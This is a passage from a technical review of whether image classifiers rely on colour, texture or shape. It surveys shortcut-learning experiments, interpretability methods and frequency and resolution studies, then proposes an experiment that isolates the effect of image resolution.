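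Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020) let the pixel's position and colour vary around an average for each class in a follow-up, *Hiding a plane with a pixel*. VGG-16 still depended on the pixel almost entirely, and a 101-layer ResNet only somewhat less. Earlier training on the objects didn't prevent this. A VGG-16 that had learned ordinary CIFAR-10 with nearly 90% accuracy fell to near chance on unaltered pictures after further training with the pixel.

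Malhotra and colleagues got very similar results when they left the pictures at 32×32 instead of enlarging them, and the networks preferred the planted feature at both sizes. The photographs and classes were the same, so this comes close to a comparison of resolution alone.

One pixel out of 50,176 is an extremely weak signal by Wolff and Wolff's measure, but it has almost no noise, whereas airplanes vary in shape and position. Low noise can evidently make up for a very small size. Wolff and Wolff tested this explanation on handwritten digits with a planted pixel for each digit. With the full variety of handwriting, the network used the pixel instead of the digits. When they trained it only on digits close to the average for their class, it learned the digits and eventually stopped using the pixel.

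The planted pixel is close to a small-scale version of the pattern in the hue reading, since it is a colour at a rough position that goes with a class. It shows that networks can learn such a pattern and ignore shape. But the pixel's position and colour both predicted the class, so the networks may have used either.

### Digits above vehicles

Simplicity bias is the tendency to learn the simplest sufficient feature. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, demonstrated it with pictures whose upper half was a handwritten digit and whose lower half was a CIFAR-10 vehicle. One class always paired a zero with a car, and the other always paired a one with a truck.

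Shah and colleagues trained four standard CNNs on pictures that each contained a digit and a vehicle, and the networks learned to separate the classes perfectly. When the digits were swapped between pictures at random, the networks' accuracy fell to chance. Swapping the vehicles changed neither their accuracy nor their confidence, even though a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

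The digit was both simpler and more reliable, so these pictures don't isolate the effect of simplicity. Shah and colleagues isolated it with artificial lists of numbers, defining a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces needed in the boundary between the classes. One number could separate the classes with a single straight cut, but with only 95% accuracy. Each of the others could separate them perfectly, but needed a boundary with six pieces. The networks used only the simple number and stopped at about 95% accuracy, although the other numbers were enough to reach 100%.

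The simplest feature depends on the classes, so simplicity bias, often given as a reason to expect networks to prefer colour, can also lead them to prefer shape. In the digit-and-vehicle pictures, the networks relied on the shape of the digit and did not use whatever colours distinguish cars from trucks. A zero and a one differ in outline but not in hue.

### Reliability and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) divides a feature's strength into two parts. Predictivity is how often the feature indicates the right class, and availability is how easily a network can extract it, for example because it is large or has high contrast. Only predictivity would affect which features an ideal classifier uses.

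For a simplified network with one hidden layer, they derived which of two features has more influence. With a few approximations, it is the one with the larger product:

strength = availability × separation

Separation is the distance between a class's average and the boundary, in standard deviations. A feature that predicts the class correctly 90% of the time has a separation of 1.28, and one that does so 80% of the time has a separation of 0.84. Suppose an object's shape is correct 90% of the time and its colour 80%. Colour then has more influence than shape if it is more than 1.28 / 0.84 ≈ 1.5 times as available.

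A ResNet-18 behaved similarly on 224×224 pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. It relied more on the larger object's colour, even when the smaller object's colour predicted the class more reliably. Size therefore had an effect even though both features were colours.

The two parts may not be independent in practice. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a feature's measured availability rose when the feature agreed with the correct label more often. The measure can also miss a feature that the network learns after another one.

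CNNs don't always learn an easy feature over a more reliable one. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2021) gave people and CNNs new objects with several features of differing reliability. The CNNs always learned the most reliable feature, while people often relied on colour or overall shape instead. Perhaps none of the features in that study was so hard to learn that a CNN would rely on an easier, less reliable one.

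### When colour should win

These experiments suggest that networks will prefer colour wherever it is the strongest and least noisy signal, at any resolution. In flower pictures, colour covers much of the image and varies little within many species, which fits the large drop in flower classifiers' accuracy in greyscale at 224×224 pixels. Colour is a less reliable signal in CIFAR-10. Blue often covers a large part of a ship photograph, but it also appears behind birds and airplanes, and cars come in many colours. By Wolff and Wolff's rule, this overlap and variation should weaken the preference for hue, even though the pictures are small.

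Image resolution would matter only through its effect on the colour, texture and shape features. If shrinking the images erased their fine texture, a network that relied on it would have to use the next strongest feature, which could be colour or coarse shape, depending on the classes.

### From planted features to photographs

Experiments with planted features probably exaggerate how completely one feature displaces the others. A network that uses a perfectly predictive feature makes almost no errors on the training pictures, so further training does little to teach it other features. Colour alone leaves many errors in CIFAR-10, which may be why networks there start with average colours and then learn other features. Malhotra and colleagues found some support for this when they planted the pixel in only 90% of the training pictures. Accuracy on pictures without the pixel was then about 70%,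 compared with near chance when every training picture had it and about 90% after ordinary training.

The pixel-count rule is also hard to apply to photographs, because nobody can say exactly which pixels show a cat's shape. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that "feature" has no rigorous general definition, and that earlier researchers used partly artificial pictures for this reason.

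Results are similar but weaker with more natural pictures. When Scimeca and colleagues trained networks on 64×64 photographs of faces in which ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the class, the networks tended to classify by ethnicity, which is partly reflected in skin colour. But no feature dominated the way colour had with the simple objects.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues used Waterbirds, a set of images that combines land and water birds with land and water backgrounds. A ResNet-18 trained to recognise the birds relied on the background more than was justified by how well it predicted the type of bird. When the bird and background didn't match, the network recognised the bird more often if the researchers had enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or removed the background's colour. Colour is therefore part of why the network relied on backgrounds, but the experiment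 doesn't show whether colour matters more than texture.

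## Colour and texture detectors inside trained networks

Researchers can study a network's units as well as its answers to altered pictures. In a CNN, a unit is one of the grids that a layer computes, and its activation at a position shows how strongly the pattern it detects occurs there. If networks classify large images by texture, some units should respond to texture and the class scores should depend on them. Texture units are easy to find, but there is much less evidence about how much the class scores depend on them.

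### The first five layers of InceptionV1

Feature visualisation produces a picture of what a unit responds to. As *Feature Visualization* (2017) explains, a program starts from random noise, works out which small changes to the pixels would raise the unit's activation, makes them and repeats. Without restrictions, this usually produces fine noise that activates the unit strongly but doesn't resemble anything in a photograph. Researchers therefore penalise fine noise, or shift and rotate the picture slightly between steps.

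Chris Olah and his collaborators at OpenAI used such pictures, together with photographs that activate each unit and the weights between layers, to sort the 1,056 units in the first five layers of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) into families. The table lists some of these families.

| Layer | Colour | Texture | Edges and shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contrast between near-opposite colours, such as blue and yellow | | Edges at one orientation (Gabor filters) |
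| 2 | Colour contrast, less dependent on position | Coarse patterns | Edges, less dependent on position |
| 3 | One colour surrounded by another | Hatching, fine and coarse textures | Lines (about 25% of units), tiny curves, corners |
| 4 | Absence of colour | Early fur detectors, borders between fine and coarse patterns | Curves, small circles, triangles, eyes |
| 5 | One colour surrounded by another | Parted fur | Object boundaries, spirals, very small heads |

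In the first layer, 85% of the units detect either lines or contrasting colours, according to *Distill*, a Dynamically Typed newsletter article about the project. Olah and his collaborators group the units into families partly for convenience, and they acknowledge that a different classification might be better.

Colour and edge detectors can also separate without anyone planning it. AlexNet's first two layers are split into two branches that can't exchange information, so that training could be spread over two processors. *Branch Specialization* reports that black-and-white edge detectors formed on one branch and coarse colour detectors on the other.

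Trained networks have colour-selective units in their deeper layers as well as their early ones. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) describes a colour selectivity index, which compares a unit's activation on colour and greyscale versions of the 100 image patches that activate it most. A unit whose activation falls from 8 to 2 in greyscale depends heavily on colour, while one that falls from 8 to 7 responds mostly to something else. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) classed 40% of the units in a CNN's first layer, 30% in its second and about 20% in deeper layers as colour-selective. Yet the standard ResNet-50 tested by Burgert and colleagues lost little accuracy in greyscale. The networks were different, but the comparison suggests that a network can have many colour units without relying much on colour.

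A unit's family also doesn't show what later layers use it for. Some units in the fourth layer, the subject of *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, respond where a fine pattern meets a coarse one. Boundary detectors in the fifth layer combine their output with colour contrast, using both texture and colour to find the edge of an object, mostly regardless of which side has which colour or texture. The study ends at the fifth layer, well before the class scores, so it can't show how much the "elephant" score depends on any of these units.

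### Shape-based networks with more texture units

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, compared both the answers and the units of three standard CNNs with those of adversarially trained copies. Adversarial training replaces each training picture with a slightly altered version, computed to mislead the network as much as possible. The table shows how it affected the networks' shape bias on the conflict pictures and their accuracy on ordinary photographs, in per cent.

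| Network | Shape bias, standard | Shape bias, adversarial | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 26 | 65 | 57 | 40 |
| GoogLeNet | 25 | 66 | 70 | 44 |
| ResNet-50 | 22 | 70 | 76 | 58 |

Other tests supported this finding. On photographs that both ResNet-50s classified correctly when intact, the standard network got 58% right after patch shuffling and the adversarially trained one 34%. But on silhouettes, the standard network got only 4% right and the adversarially trained one 22%.

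Chen and colleagues then labelled the units with a method called Network Dissection. It compares the area where a unit is active with areas that people have marked in photographs as, say, "striped", "red" or "dog":

score = area in both / area in either

If a unit is active on 300 pixels, a striped area covers 200, and the two overlap on 100, the score is 100 / 400 = 0.25. Each unit gets the label with the highest score.

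The adversarially trained GoogLeNet had 102% more colour units and 34% more texture units than the standard one, but 20% fewer object units and 26% fewer part units, even though it classifies by shape. Its kernels were also smoother in almost all layers, which helps to block pixel noise.

A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet also combined a strong shape bias with more texture and colour units. After further training on ordinary ImageNet photographs, it classified 80% of the conflict pictures by texture but had fewer texture units and more object and part units. So the number of texture units is a poor guide to whether a network classifies by texture.

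To see what the units contribute, Chen and colleagues set them to zero one at a time and counted how many answers to the conflict pictures changed. One AlexNet unit labelled "spiralled" responds to round things such as wheels and clocks. Removing it changed 18 answers that had matched the shape and 22 that had matched the texture. On average, removing a texture unit from the standard AlexNet changed almost twice as many texture answers as shape answers. But the intact network gave nearly three times as many texture answers as shape answers, so a given shape answer was at least as likely to change as a given texture answer, and the texture units evidently helped with both.

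The labels are rough. In a list published by MIT CSAIL, only 13 of the 96 units in a network's first layer reach a score of 0.04, and the best score is 0.11. One of the 13 is labelled "sky", but a first-layer unit receives only a small patch of the picture, so it presumably responds to something like smooth blue. The adversarially trained AlexNet gained 40 sky units, which Network Dissection counts as object units, and some of those may really be colour units.

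### Predicting colour and texture from a layer

Information can also be spread over many units. A linear probe tests for this by fitting a weighted sum of a layer's activations to a property of the picture, as Hermann and colleagues did for shape. In *Interpreting Intentionally Flawed Models with Linear Probes*, Graziani, Müller and Andrearczyk (2019) fitted probes for 11 measures of colour, such as the share of blue pixels, and six of texture, such as contrast. They trained one InceptionV3 to recognise 47 kinds of texture, and another on the same pictures with random labels.

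Probes for orange, red, overall colourfulness and four of the texture measures worked clearly better in the network trained with correct labels than in the one trained with random labels. Probes for blue, green, five other colours and the other two texture measures did not differ significantly between the networks. Random labels do not link any colour to a class, but a probe could still recover the share of blue pixels from an early layer of the network trained on them. A successful probe for blue is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned blue as a feature of a class.

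Graziani and colleagues suggest that the network uses colour and texture to memorise the random labels. It may instead simply preserve this information, since training puts little pressure on the early layers to remove it. The probes failed badly in an untrained network, but the errors are implausibly large. The average squared error for cyan was about 200,000, although the share of cyan pixels can only lie between 0 and 1. Always predicting the average share would have given a far smaller error, so the fitting must have failed. Hermann and Lampinen recovered colour from untrained networks without difficulty.

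### Which textures lead to which classes

*Explorations in Texture Learning*, the study in which dotted pictures were classified as bibs, links textures directly to ImageNet classes without examining the hidden layers. Its 5,640 pictures come from the collection that Graziani and colleagues used. The table shows how often the ResNet-50 gave its two most frequent answers for some of the textures.

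| Texture | Most frequent class | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Honeycombed | honeycomb, 73% | chain mail, 7% |
| Cobwebbed | spider web, 66% | poncho, 5% |
| Striped | zebra, 38% | tiger, 17% |
| Dotted | bib, 25% | shower curtain, 15% |
| Paisley | velvet, 22% | wool, 11% |
| Scaly | honeycomb, 14% | tile roof, 7% |
| Freckled | lipstick, 10% | seat belt, 8% |
| Smeared | mask, 6% | velvet, 5% |

Some honeycombed pictures show real honeycombs, but others show things like bathroom tiles, so the network had learned a pattern that it also recognises in other objects. A 152-layer ResNet linked dots with bibs even more strongly, classifying 42% of the dotted pictures as "bib". A brief look through the training photographs turned up several bibs with polka dots.

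Neither fish nor reptiles are among the network's three most frequent answers for pictures with a scaly texture, although one would expect them to be. The network may recognise these animals by shape or colour, or their scales may vary too little in the training photographs for it to recognise other scales.

Only eight of the 47 textures led to a single class more than a quarter of the time. The network also has to choose a class even when a picture contains no object. "Velvet" was among the top three answers for 19 textures, including marbled, wrinkled and grooved ones, so it may be the network's default for pictures that show only a surface. Since the pictures were in colour, hue may also have influenced some of the answers.

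### How far to trust the visualisations

The evidence for the families in InceptionV1 comes partly from feature visualisation. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed that this method can be badly misleading. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that distinguishes photographs from visualisations and processes the two differently. They could then make a unit's visualisation show any image they chose, such as the Mona Lisa. When they swapped the visualisations of all the units in the last layer, accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

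People rarely tamper with networks like this, so they also tested an ordinary InceptionV1. They made a visualisation for each class and compared the activations it caused in each layer with those caused by photographs of the class. They scored the similarity on a scale where 1 is typical of two photographs of the same class and 0 is typical of photographs of different classes. The score was close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers, which means that the activations for a visualisation of "cat" were about as different from those for a cat photograph as the activations for a pizza photograph would be.

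This is a serious objection to visualisations of whole classes, but it matters less for the colour-contrast and edge units. The test used only visualisations made for the last layer. A unit in the first layer responds directly to the pixels, so a visualisation has few unusual ways to activate it.

A visualisation can also be incomplete. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit whose visualisation looked like the top of a dog's head. More varied visualisations, and photographs that activated the unit, indicated that it responded mostly to fur. It also responded to a spoon with a similar texture and colour, so even the photographs don't show whether texture or colour mattered.

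*High-Low Frequency Detectors* argues that feature visualisation reveals causes, because the program changes the picture in ways that make the unit fire. This rules out patterns that merely accompany the real cause, but it doesn't show that the same pattern activates the unit in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis about it. To confirm one, researchers can intervene on the units while the network processes real pictures.

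### Separating and editing mixed units

Switching off a single unit can be hard to interpret, because some units respond to unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 responds to the faces of cats and foxes and also to car bodies. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to separate such mixtures. It rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of directions from a long list:

activations ≈ baseline + strength 1 × direction 1 + strength 2 × direction 2 + …

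Its training rewards accurate sums and penalises using many directions at once. Researchers usually call these directions features, but calling them "components" avoids confusion with class features.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied the method to the same five layers. One second-layer unit that Olah and his collaborators could not classify split into components for brightness gradients, colour contrast and edges. A fifth-layer unit for boundaries with fur on one side split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. Gorton also found detectors for curves at orientations that no single unit covered. Counting units by family can therefore miss some detectors and combine others. Gorton did not test how the components affect the class scores.

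Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, tested how changing components inside transformers affects their predictions. They used a sparse autoencoder to split each image patch's 768 activations in a CLIP model into 24,576 possible components. To test a component, they changed its strength, converted the components back into activations, added whatever the autoencoder had failed to reproduce, and ran the rest of the network on the result. When they weakened a component they had identified as "blue feathers" in a photograph of a blue jay, the predicted species changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage.

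They also suppressed a "sand" component in DINOv2, a model trained on pictures without labels or captions. A classifier that labels each part of the scene then relabelled the beach as "earth, ground" and "water" but left the other labels nearly unchanged.

The blue jay photograph is direct evidence that a class score can depend on a component of the network that represents colour. But it is only one photograph, and the name "blue feathers" comes from looking at patches that activate the component strongly, so the component could represent the blue, the feathers or both. The same ambiguity applies to sand, which has both a texture and a colour.

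The position of a high activation can be misleading because a transformer mixes information from the whole picture. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) traced activations back to the patches that caused them, which were often not the patches where the component was active. One component seemed to respond to open mouths, but its activation also depended on the eyes and nose.

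Colour and texture components often fire in the same places, so looking at those places can't separate them. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) instead strengthen or weaken a component and use a decoder to turn the edited activations back into a picture. One component was active on birds' pale tails, but the example photographs didn't show whether it responded to the tail's colour, its pose or a bird in flight. Strengthening it turned the tail white, which suggests that it responds to colour.

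Gu and colleagues measured how much the edited pictures help by asking a language model to predict which of two new photographs would activate a component more. For DINOv3 on bird photographs, it was right 73.0% of the time after seeing photographs with high and low activations, and 74.8% when it also saw the edited pictures. The edited pictures improved predictions in seven of eight comparisons, by at most 1.8 points, and made them slightly worse for DINOv3 on ImageNet photographs. The edits were also imprecise, moving the activation in the intended direction 87.0% of the time for components of the whole picture but only 64.4% of the time for components of single patches.

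None of these studies compares the total effect of colour, texture and shape components on a network's class scores. Researchers could use edited pictures to sort the components into these groups, then remove one group at a time and measure how much accuracy drops for each class. On CIFAR-10, this would show whether the "ship" score depends mainly on components for blue or on those for the outline of a hull.

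## Testing the effect of resolution itself

Comparing CIFAR-10 networks with ImageNet networks can't show that resolution matters, because the data sets and the usual ways of training on them also differ in other respects.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Image size | 32×32 | Usually 224×224 |
| Classes | 10, all broad | 1,000, many of them narrow |
| Training pictures | 50,000 | About 1.28 million |
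| Usual random crop | Shifts the picture by a few pixels | Enlarges a region that may cover only 8% of the photograph |
| First layer of the usual ResNet | 3×3 kernels at every pixel | 7×7 kernels at every second pixel |

Any of the last four differences could change what a network learns. Hermann and colleagues suggest that a network may have to use texture to tell ImageNet's many dog breeds apart, because their shapes are so similar. They also found that replacing random crops with the centre of each photograph raised the shape bias of all four networks they tested, including the ResNet-50.

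Using the same network for every data set removes only some of these differences. In *Shape Prior is Not All You Need*, Chung and Park fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on four other data sets and scored its bias with an older method and one of their own. They conclude that all four resulting networks favour texture, to a degree that depends on the data. But the two methods give conflicting results. For a data set of car photographs, the older method assigns 1,496 of the network's units to shape and 552 to texture, while theirs gives a shape score of 0.005 and a texture score of 0.79. Their method also gave a texture score of 0.96 and a shape score of 0.17 to a network they had trained to classify by shape and ignore texture. These scores are therefore weak evidence about a network's use of shape or texture.

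### Slow and fast changes across a picture

Several studies have addressed the question using spatial frequency, the number of times a pattern repeats across a picture. Each of a picture's three colour channels is a sum of waves of different frequencies. The waves with frequency 0 give the average colour. A change from pale sky at the top to dark sea at the bottom is about half a cycle, while ripples 5 pixels apart in a 224-pixel picture repeat about 45 times. Low frequencies therefore carry broad areas of colour and the rough outlines of objects, and high frequencies carry fine texture and sharp edges.

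A 32×32 image can show at most 16 cycles of a wave across its width, because each cycle needs at least one light and one dark pixel. A 224×224 image can show up to 112. Shrinking the larger image to 32×32 keeps only the lowest-frequency waves, about 2% of the total (1,024 of 50,176 in each colour channel).

### CIFAR-10 networks and broad areas of colour

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and split test pictures into low-frequency and high-frequency versions at a frequency of 12. They show eight pictures that the network classified correctly from the high-frequency versions alone, in which people can barely see anything. The low-frequency versions keep the colours and look almost the same as the originals to people, but the network misclassified all eight, so it can't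 have recognised these pictures mainly by their broad areas of colour.

Eight chosen pictures don't show how common this is. Lin, Gao and Sang (2022), in *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification*, tested a ResNet-50 on the whole CIFAR-10 test set. The network classified 27% of the images correctly when given only frequencies above 12, and did no better than guessing when given only those above 16. High frequencies can therefore contribute to a classification, but they are rarely enough on their own.

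The table gives accuracy, in per cent, for the opposite test, which keeps only the low frequencies. Wang, Wu and colleagues trained new networks on the filtered pictures and tested them on ordinary ones. Lin and colleagues trained on ordinary pictures and tested on filtered ones.

| Highest frequency kept | Share of waves kept | Trained on filtered, tested on ordinary | Trained on ordinary, tested on filtered |
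|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 61.7 | 16.0 |
| 8 | 19% | 71.5 | 32.2 |
| 12 | 43% | 75.2 | 81.5 |
| 16 | 78% | 77.1 | 90.6 |

A picture limited to frequencies up to 4 holds about as much information as one of 7×7 pixels. A network trained on such pictures classified 62% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 86% after ordinary training. This fits the earlier result with random pixels. But the network trained on ordinary pictures got only 16% right when shown only broad colours and blurred outlines. It should have done much better if it recognised classes mainly by colour areas.

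The 16% may understate how much the network uses low frequencies, because such blurry pictures were new to it. The figure may also depend on details of the filter or network. Şirin and colleagues describe an earlier CIFAR-10 study in which removing all frequencies above 4.25 from the test pictures lowered accuracy by at most 24%.

Şirin and colleagues avoided the problem of unfamiliar pictures by filtering both the training and the test pictures. When they removed the average colour and the 20 slowest waves in each channel, a ResNet-50 classified CIFAR-10 0.6% better than without the filtering. The gain is hardly more than the variation between training runs, but a network can evidently learn CIFAR-10 without the broadest areas of colour. Accuracy fell sharply only when they removed more. This is stronger evidence than greyscale conversion in one respect, because the filtering also removes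 the broad pattern of brightness, such as a pale upper half. But it leaves smaller patches of colour, and the experiment doesn't show what a network uses when the broad colours are available.

Wang, Wu and colleagues got a very different result when they removed all frequencies up to 4 from the training pictures only. Their network then classified just 20% of ordinary test pictures correctly. This was probably because the test pictures contained strong low frequencies that were absent from the training pictures, so the low accuracy is weak evidence about how much information the high frequencies hold.

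Both teams also found that networks learn low frequencies first. After one pass through the data, the ResNet-18 already recognised about 40% of its training pictures from frequencies up to 4. Lin and colleagues measured which frequencies most influenced the loss at each stage, and found that the peak moved from low to high within about 20 passes. These results and the 16% for a fully trained network suggest that networks depend less on broad colours as training continues, as they did in the experiments that gave pictures the colours of another class.

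Lin and colleagues then changed the data to find out what causes this order. They used trained filters to strengthen the high frequencies of the CIFAR-10 pictures, either with a different filter for each class or with filters unrelated to the class. In both cases, the network learned the strengthened frequencies early. Only the class-specific filters made the finished network better at using them, with 68% accuracy from frequencies above 12, compared with 27% for ordinary training and 16% for the unrelated filters. A frequency's strength therefore affects how early the network learns it, while its link to the class affects how well the finished network uses it. Both effects appeared with the image size fixed at 32×32.

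### Different frequencies for different classes

An average over a data set can hide large differences between its classes. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues first tested this on four data sets of artificial 32×32 pictures, each with four classes. One class contained waves from a single band of frequencies, and this band was different in each data set. A ResNet-18 always learned this class first, even when its band was the highest. A network trained on small pictures therefore doesn't have to begin with low frequencies if higher ones distinguish a class more clearly.

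They then used photographs from ten ImageNet classes. For each class, they removed one frequency at a time and recorded how much the network's loss increased. They then filtered all the test pictures to keep only the 5% of frequencies that mattered most to that class, and showed them to the network. If the network recognises zebras but also labels many other pictures "zebra", those few frequencies are enough to push it towards that answer. The table gives the share of the class the network still recognised, followed by the share of other pictures it wrongly assigned to the class.

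| Class | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 trained on repainted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 80%, 12% | 16%, 5% | 6%, 0% |
| Container ship | 54%, 19% | 70%, 23% | 6%, 6% |
| Siamese cat | 80%, 4% | 42%, 4% | 98%, 55% |
| Airliner | 8%, 0% | 54%, 22% | 46%, 13% |
| Wagon | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues conclude that the frequencies for "zebra" and "container ship" carry texture, and that those for "Siamese cat" carry shape when the training pictures have misleading textures. In a separate test of the zebra class, a network classified a person in zebra-patterned clothes as "zebra" with 99.8% confidence, but gave that class only 2% for a horse, which has a zebra's shape without the stripes. It classified the horse as an ox, which is reasonable because "horse" wasn't one of its classes.

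"Texture on large images" is too general a description even for ten classes. The zebra fits it well, but the wagon, in the same data set, had no small set of sufficient frequencies in any of these networks. A larger network from the same family also depended much less on the zebra's frequencies.

### Average colour in large pictures of surfaces

Large pictures that show only surfaces should be the most likely to make a network rely on texture. Şirin and colleagues trained networks on several collections of such pictures, including ground, fabric and tissue, at 224×224 pixels. The networks relied heavily on the lowest frequencies even though the higher ones were more useful. Removing only the average colour from the ground pictures, in both training and testing, raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 69% to 76%, averaged over six training settings. The same change raised a small vision transformer's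 accuracy on the tissue pictures from 78% to 82%.

This result challenges the idea that large images lead networks to learn texture. The images contained texture that would have given better accuracy, but the network relied partly on a simpler feature instead. That feature included brightness as well as colour, since the researchers had to remove the lowest frequencies from both to get the full benefit. They attribute these frequencies to background effects such as shading and the camera. Photographs of everyday objects may not have such consistent lighting within a class, so the result doesn't refute the texture claim for ImageNet.

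Image size also doesn't determine how much a model depends on average colour. Removing the average colour from the 224-pixel ground pictures lowered accuracy by 14% for a CLIP model, 6% for DINOv2 and 3% for the larger DINOv3, using a simple classifier trained on each model's features. The ResNet-50's accuracy had fallen by 28%.

A comparison across three object data sets also counts against the hypothesis that networks learn small images as broad colours and large ones as fine texture. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18s while randomly deleting 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies from the training pictures. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny ImageNet (64×64) and 35% on ImageNet. If the hypothesis were right, the loss should have been greatest on CIFAR-10, which has the smallest images.

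The comparison is not fully direct, because "low" frequency means something different in each data set. Maiya and colleagues used the 64 frequencies of an 8×8-pixel block, which spans a quarter of the width of a CIFAR-10 picture but only a 28th of the width of an ImageNet picture. The lowest quarter of these frequencies includes a wave that repeats every 4 pixels, which is fine enough to depict fur in an ImageNet picture. The 35% may therefore include a good deal of lost texture.

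Maiya and colleagues also found that an attacker can best exploit high frequencies on CIFAR-10 and low to middle frequencies on the two ImageNet datasets. The pattern was similar when they changed the image size, so they attribute it to the datasets. This is some evidence against an effect of resolution, though sensitivity to an attack isn't the same as reliance on a feature in ordinary pictures.

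### The same pictures at several sizes

The best way to isolate resolution is to train on the same pictures at different sizes. *Size Matters* (Richter, Byttner and colleagues, 2021) did this with ImageNet. It trained each network on pictures of 224×224 pixels, on the same pictures shrunk to 32×32, and on the shrunken pictures enlarged back to 224×224, which restores no detail. The table shows each network's accuracy as a share of its accuracy with the 224×224 originals.

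| Network | 32×32 | 32×32, enlarged to 224×224 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 15% | 66% |
| ResNet-18 | 46% | 67% |
| ResNet-50 | 28% | 72% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 19% | 64% |

The ResNet-50 lost 72% of its accuracy on the small pictures, but only 28% when they were enlarged. Lost detail therefore accounts for well under half of the drop. The rest comes from how the network shrinks its grids. A standard ResNet-50 reduces their width 32-fold, so a 224-pixel picture ends as a 7×7 grid, but a 32-pixel picture ends as a single position, which leaves the later layers with no neighbouring positions to combine.

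A ResNet-18 classified 84.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly at 32×32, 92.8% when they were enlarged to 224×224, and 86.8% at 1,024×1,024, although enlarging them added no detail. When Richter and colleagues instead placed the 32×32 pictures on a black 160×160 canvas, the work was spread over the layers much as it was at 32×32. The size of the object in pixels therefore matters more than the size of the picture.

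Richter and colleagues measured accuracy, not what the networks relied on. Şirin and colleagues measured reliance on average colour at 224, 112 and 56 pixels, and found that it rose as the pictures shrank. But they didn't enlarge the small pictures again, so the rise could come from lost detail or from the network's geometry. Their pictures also showed surfaces, with little shape for a network to use.

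Blurring removes detail without changing the number of pixels. When Hermann and colleagues blurred half of the training pictures, their ResNet-50's shape bias rose only from 19.5% to 25%. Lu and colleagues found that gradually sharpening the pictures also raised shape bias only a little, and that letting the colours develop gradually as well added another 3 points. Neither team tested whether the networks also came to rely more on colour.

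No study seems to have trained networks on the same photographs of objects at several resolutions and then measured their reliance on colour, texture and shape. The experiment with a planted pixel comes close, and it gave similar results at 32 and 224 pixels, but it did not test the features that photographs naturally contain.

### A proposed experiment

The following design is a proposal for such a study. It would use three sets of ten classes, so that guessing always gives 10%:

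- ten broad classes like those of CIFAR-10, taken from full-size ImageNet photographs, as Belrose and colleagues did for their 64-pixel CIFARNet
- ten species of bird, which often differ in colour
- ten breeds of dog, which differ less in colour

Each class would have 1,000 training photographs, roughly as many as ImageNet has for a single breed. The experimenter would crop every photograph so that the object spans about three quarters of the frame's width, leaving room for the sky or water behind it. Training would use mirror images but no random crops or colour changes.

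The experimenter would then train a ResNet-50 on the photographs at 32, 64, 128 and 224 pixels, and again on each of the three smaller versions after enlargement to 224. That makes seven conditions. For any measure, such as the accuracy lost in greyscale, two subtractions separate the causes:

effect of lost detail = result at 32, enlarged − result at 224

effect of geometry = result at 32 − result at 32, enlarged

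Suppose greyscale conversion lowers accuracy by 5 points at 224 pixels, 9 at 32 pixels after enlargement, and 20 at 32 pixels without it. Lost detail then accounts for 4 points of the 15-point increase, and using a network built for larger images accounts for the other 11. Someone who compared only the first and last figures would mistake the whole increase for evidence that small images make networks depend on colour.

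The experimenter would run four tests on every network. They would make the test pictures at 224 pixels and then shrink them the same way as the training pictures, so that all networks get versions of the same picture.

- *Greyscale.* This measures reliance on colour.
- *Average colour only.* Each picture becomes a uniform field of its average colour, which tests whether that colour is sufficient.
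- *Synthesised texture only.* A texture-synthesis program makes a new picture with the surface statistics of the object but without its outline. It has to be grey, because otherwise the network could answer by colour.
- *Shuffled tiles.* A 4×4 grid gives tiles about a third as wide as the object, which mostly breaks up global shape. An 8×8 grid gives tiles about a sixth as wide, which also cuts through the parts. A control picture would have the false lines between tiles but no shuffling.

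The tiles have to scale with the object, because a 28-pixel tile covers an eighth of the width of a 224-pixel picture but nearly the full width of a 32-pixel one. Object size also affects other tests. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) found that most models chose by shape less often as the shapes in the test pictures got larger, and Wolff and Wolff found that shrinking the object led to more choices by shape.

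Networks trained on small pictures will be less accurate to begin with, so each network's accuracy on altered pictures should be reported relative to its accuracy on unaltered ones, after correcting for guessing. Training a separate network on each kind of altered picture would also help. If a network trained on grey textures can't classify them either, an ordinary network's failure on them only shows that they contain too little information.

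### What each account predicts

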